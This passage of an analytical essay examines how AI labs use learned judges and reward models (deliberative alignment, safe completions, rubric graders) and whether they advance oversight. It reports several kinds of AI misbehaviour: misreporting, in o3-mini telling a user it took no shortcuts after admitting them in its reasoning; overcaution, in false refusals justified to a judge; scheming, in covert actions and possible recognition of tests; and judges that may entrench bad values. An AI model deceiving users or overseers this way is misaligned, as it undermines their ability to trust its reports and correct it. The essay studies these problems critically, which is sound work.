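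Credits and shared authors provide more direct evidence. DeepSeek credits Constitutional AI for the way V3 judged its own open-ended answers. Jan Leike co-wrote the 2017 paper on preferences, the 2018 agenda and the 2022 work on critiques. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown worked on both the 2017 paper and Constitutional AI. Alec Helyar, Andrea Vallone and Alex Beutel worked on rule-based rewards and then on both methods OpenAI used to make its reasoning models safe.

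The motives for using learned reward models have changed more than the methods. *DeepSeek-V4* describes reward models "tailored to specific success criteria" and presents its post-training as a way to enhance the model's capabilities. A company can use oversight researchers' tools without sharing their concern about systems that people cannot judge.

The scalar reward model has the best-documented origins. Bai and colleagues trace it to the 2017 paper, and DeepSeek has since dropped it. The rubric graders that replaced it were influenced by both lines of research, but there is too little published evidence to say which contributed more.

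### Deliberative alignment: a judge that can read the rules

OpenAI's reasoning models are the clearest case of direct use. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company taught its o-series models to reason about written safety policies:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. For each safety-related prompt, it adds the text of the relevant policy. A model then writes out reasoning that refers to the policy, followed by an answer.
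3. A judge with access to the policy filters these examples. OpenAI removes the policy text from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on what remains, so the model has to learn the rules by heart.
4. During reinforcement learning, the same judge scores new answers with the policy in front of it.

People write the rules, but they do not have to write or label any answers. Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* sums the method up as "constitutional AI + chain of thought". OpenAI emphasises that Constitutional AI differs because it uses its principles only to produce training data, so the trained model never learns the text itself. The two descriptions are compatible, since in both methods a model judges answers against written rules, and OpenAI also teaches those rules to the model being trained.

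OpenAI reports that o1 resisted prompts designed to get around its safeguards better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did, and refused fewer harmless requests. These models differ in far more than their safety training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the judge.

The company later used the same approach against scheming, in which a model secretly works against its instructions. According to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, training on rules against scheming cut the rate of covert actions in tests from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. Some serious failures remained, and OpenAI warns that the models may have become better at recognising tests, in which case the improvement in ordinary use would be smaller.

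The judge in the reinforcement learning stage sees the answer but not the reasoning that led to it. This is an advantage because OpenAI relies on reading its models' reasoning to detect misconduct, and a reward for reasoning that looks good could teach a model to disguise misconduct.

Halstead and Westover point out a drawback. They asked o3-mini to work through a factoring program by hand without skipping steps, and then report whether it had skipped any. In its reasoning, the model acknowledged that it had taken shortcuts, but it told the user that it had not. A judge that sees only the answer cannot detect this lie, so it may reward the false report above an honest admission. Halstead and Westover predict that more training of this kind would make such lies more common.

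The mechanism is plausible, but their evidence for it is weak. They compared o1 with o1-preview, which had not gone through this reinforcement learning stage, and found more lying in o1. But the percentages they report do not match their table, and o1 may also have had other training that o1-preview had not.

### Safe completions: scoring the answer instead of the refusal

Deliberative alignment taught o1 and o3 to decide whether to comply or refuse, which made their behaviour depend heavily on wording. In one example, o3 gave full technical details for igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance, but refused when the same question was worded more suspiciously. For GPT-5, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues changed what the judges score (*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, 2025).

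Two reward models read the prompt and the final response, again without the reasoning. One gives a safety score $s$ between 0 and 1, according to how badly the response breaks OpenAI's policy. The other gives a helpfulness score $h$ between 0 and 1. A response can earn a high $h$ by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal and offering useful alternatives. The reward is the product

$$r = h \cdot s$$

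Suppose a user asks how car thieves work. OpenAI's policy allows a broad overview of well-known methods but no practical instructions. With invented scores, the rewards might be:

| Response | $h$ | $s$ | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Instructions with some details left vague | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| Overview of common methods | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Refusal with advice on protecting a car | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
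| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

Multiplication prevents a helpful answer from making up for a serious violation, as it can under rubrics that add up points. It also gives a bare refusal little credit, whereas R1's safety reward could give it full marks. But the product is a strict limit only when $s$ is zero. In the second row, a mild violation earns slightly more than the safe overview, so a safety judge that is too lenient about borderline answers would teach the policy to write them.

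Yuan and colleagues tested the method by training two versions of a smaller reasoning model that differed only in their safety training. They also compared GPT-5 with o3. For both comparisons, human reviewers read pairs of responses to 2,000 real prompts about illicit behaviour, without knowing which model wrote which. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's policy, so they had to apply their own idea of safety.

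| Reviewers' judgement | Smaller model, refusal training | Smaller model, safe completions | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses rated safe (per cent) | 87 | 90 | 85 | 90 |
| Judged the more helpful of the two (per cent) | 30 | 53 | 32 | 56 |

This is some of the best evidence for any learned judge outside mathematics, because it combines a controlled experiment with blinded human readers. The experiment shows that the choice of what to score matters a great deal, but it did not measure how much a learned judge adds, because it included no model trained without one.

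The automatic results should be read with more caution. On prompts with clearly harmful intent, helpfulness rose by more than 1 point on a scale from 1 to 4. By definition, a bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal with safety advice scores 2, so adding advice to refusals would produce most of this gain. The smaller model also became slightly less safe on one group of malicious prompts, those about illicit behaviour.

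When the new models failed, their answers were usually less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, a model grader rated 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's. This comparison is between two production models, so improvements other than the reward may have contributed to the difference.

Yuan and colleagues note that Anthropic's February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet reports a preference for responses that both comply with policy and are more helpful. They see this as an implicit version of the same balance, without a formula that combines the two scores.

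### Would the judges have come anyway?

The fourth premise is the hardest to test, because nobody can rerun the past decade without oversight research. The 2017 paper provides evidence that others might have developed the method. It lists ten studies from 2011 to 2016 that learned from human ratings or rankings, and says that two papers by Akrour and colleagues had taken the same basic approach. Those experiments used small problems and hand-designed features, and Christiano and colleagues' contribution was to scale the approach up.

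Weak models may have held back progress more than a lack of ideas did. In Mu and colleagues' work, the smallest grader judged propositions correctly 44 per cent of the time and the largest 94 per cent. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models could use critiques to improve their answers, but small ones could not. Rubric graders would have been of little use in 2018 even if someone had proposed them.

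Oversight researchers may still have made the technique arrive sooner. Paul Christiano, the 2017 paper's first author, recalls that most machine-learning researchers he spoke to before the paper thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations. A working demonstration was therefore useful, although this is only one person's recollection.

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano defends his work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) against the charge that it sped up dangerous AI. He argues that RLHF contributed little to commercial success at the time, since imitation worked nearly as well, and that others would almost certainly have developed it by the time it mattered more. He thinks ChatGPT succeeded mainly because the public had not noticed how capable language models had become.

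Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF and guessed that the product had drawn about $10 billion of extra investment into AI. He also doubted that others would soon have done the same work. He thought Anthropic was the only other laboratory focused on capabilities that had built its own RLHF system, and he discounted it because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. But DeepMind had trained a chatbot called Sparrow with RLHF in 2022.

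The two sides looked for evidence in OpenAI's earlier models. The company trained text-davinci-002 to imitate highly rated answers and text-davinci-003 with a reward model. Christiano saw only a modest difference between them, but another commenter pointed out that their pretraining data might have differed too. Habryka cited the erratic behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot as a sign of what happens without RLHF, but that argument depended on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained the chatbot.

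Christiano's and Habryka's estimates ended up closer than their first exchange suggested. Christiano accepted that $10 billion was possible as a share of $200–500 billion in total AI investment. He guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by 1 to 4 weeks, while Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks. Both guesses are rough and concern the whole product rather than its reward model.

Another commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* concluded that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, its safety benefits would have come anyway too, so the research had no net effect. Christiano replied that doing things sooner and in a different way matters. This is reasonable, but it applies to harm as well as benefit, so anyone who credits oversight research with making learned judges arrive sooner must also hold it partly responsible for whatever those judges speed up.

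DeepSeekMath-V2's graders closely resemble earlier work on critiques, but DeepSeek used them to improve a model's capabilities in mathematics. If learned judges work equally well in other fields where no program can check the answers, they will extend reinforcement learning to much more of the work people do for a living.

Learned judges could improve safety because a judge given written rules can enforce norms that no program can check. The human comparisons of safe completions support this for harmful requests. OpenAI also reports that reinforcement learning on a small amount of data about beneficial traits made a model more truthful and more open to correction. It also improved on separate tests of deception and reward hacking, even when training covered only one domain.

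Leike and colleagues argued that making a system safer by training it to follow its user's intentions should not reduce its performance, because otherwise developers would have a reason to skip the training. A method that meets this standard will spread quickly, including to companies that want it only for its effect on performance.

### Do today's judges solve the oversight problem?

Most of today's judges imitate the judgement of people or other models. This is useful because it makes human or expert judgement cheaper to apply millions of times. But the oversight problem begins with work that those people or models cannot evaluate reliably.

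Leike and colleagues proposed that AI should help a person evaluate such work. In current training, the judge usually decides alone, and people check a sample of the results. Bai and colleagues argued that people can rely on AI supervisors only if the supervisors keep pace in ability with the systems they supervise and remain aligned with people's goals. DeepSeek-V4 is a good attempt to meet the first condition, since its judge can improve along with its policy, but it is harder to establish that a judge remains aligned with people's goals.

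In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that OpenAI's method works well for everyday safety, such as refusing dangerous requests. He objects to it for more capable systems, because a model that judges its own outputs during training could entrench any mistake in its starting values or in the written rules. OpenAI checks the results against human evaluations afterwards, but this catches only problems that people can recognise. Mowshowitz does not show that this entrenchment has happened, but the policy that learned to justify false refusals to its judge is a small example of how a training loop can reinforce a bad standard.

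Written critiques do not remove this difficulty. Saunders and colleagues compared models' ability to tell good answers from bad ones with their ability to explain what was wrong. They found no clear sign that the second ability was catching up with the first as models grew. A generative reward model may therefore judge an answer correctly for reasons its critique leaves out, so a person reading the critique would learn less than the model can detect.

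DeepSeekMath-V2 comes closest to supervision that people could not easily provide themselves, because it replaced human labels with automated checking once errors in its proofs became hard to find. It had the advantage of working on proofs, where an alleged gap is fairly easy to check. There is no comparable way to check a complaint that a story lacks tension or that a patient needed a gentler answer.

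Saunders and colleagues did devise a test that developers could adapt for such tasks. They had people write deliberately misleading summaries, so the researchers knew which flaw each one contained. Evaluators found the planted flaw 50 per cent more often with a model's help. For medical advice, physicians could write fluent answers that each contain one dangerous error, and other physicians could look for it with and without the judge's critique. If the critique helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, the judge would be extending human oversight rather than just imitating it.
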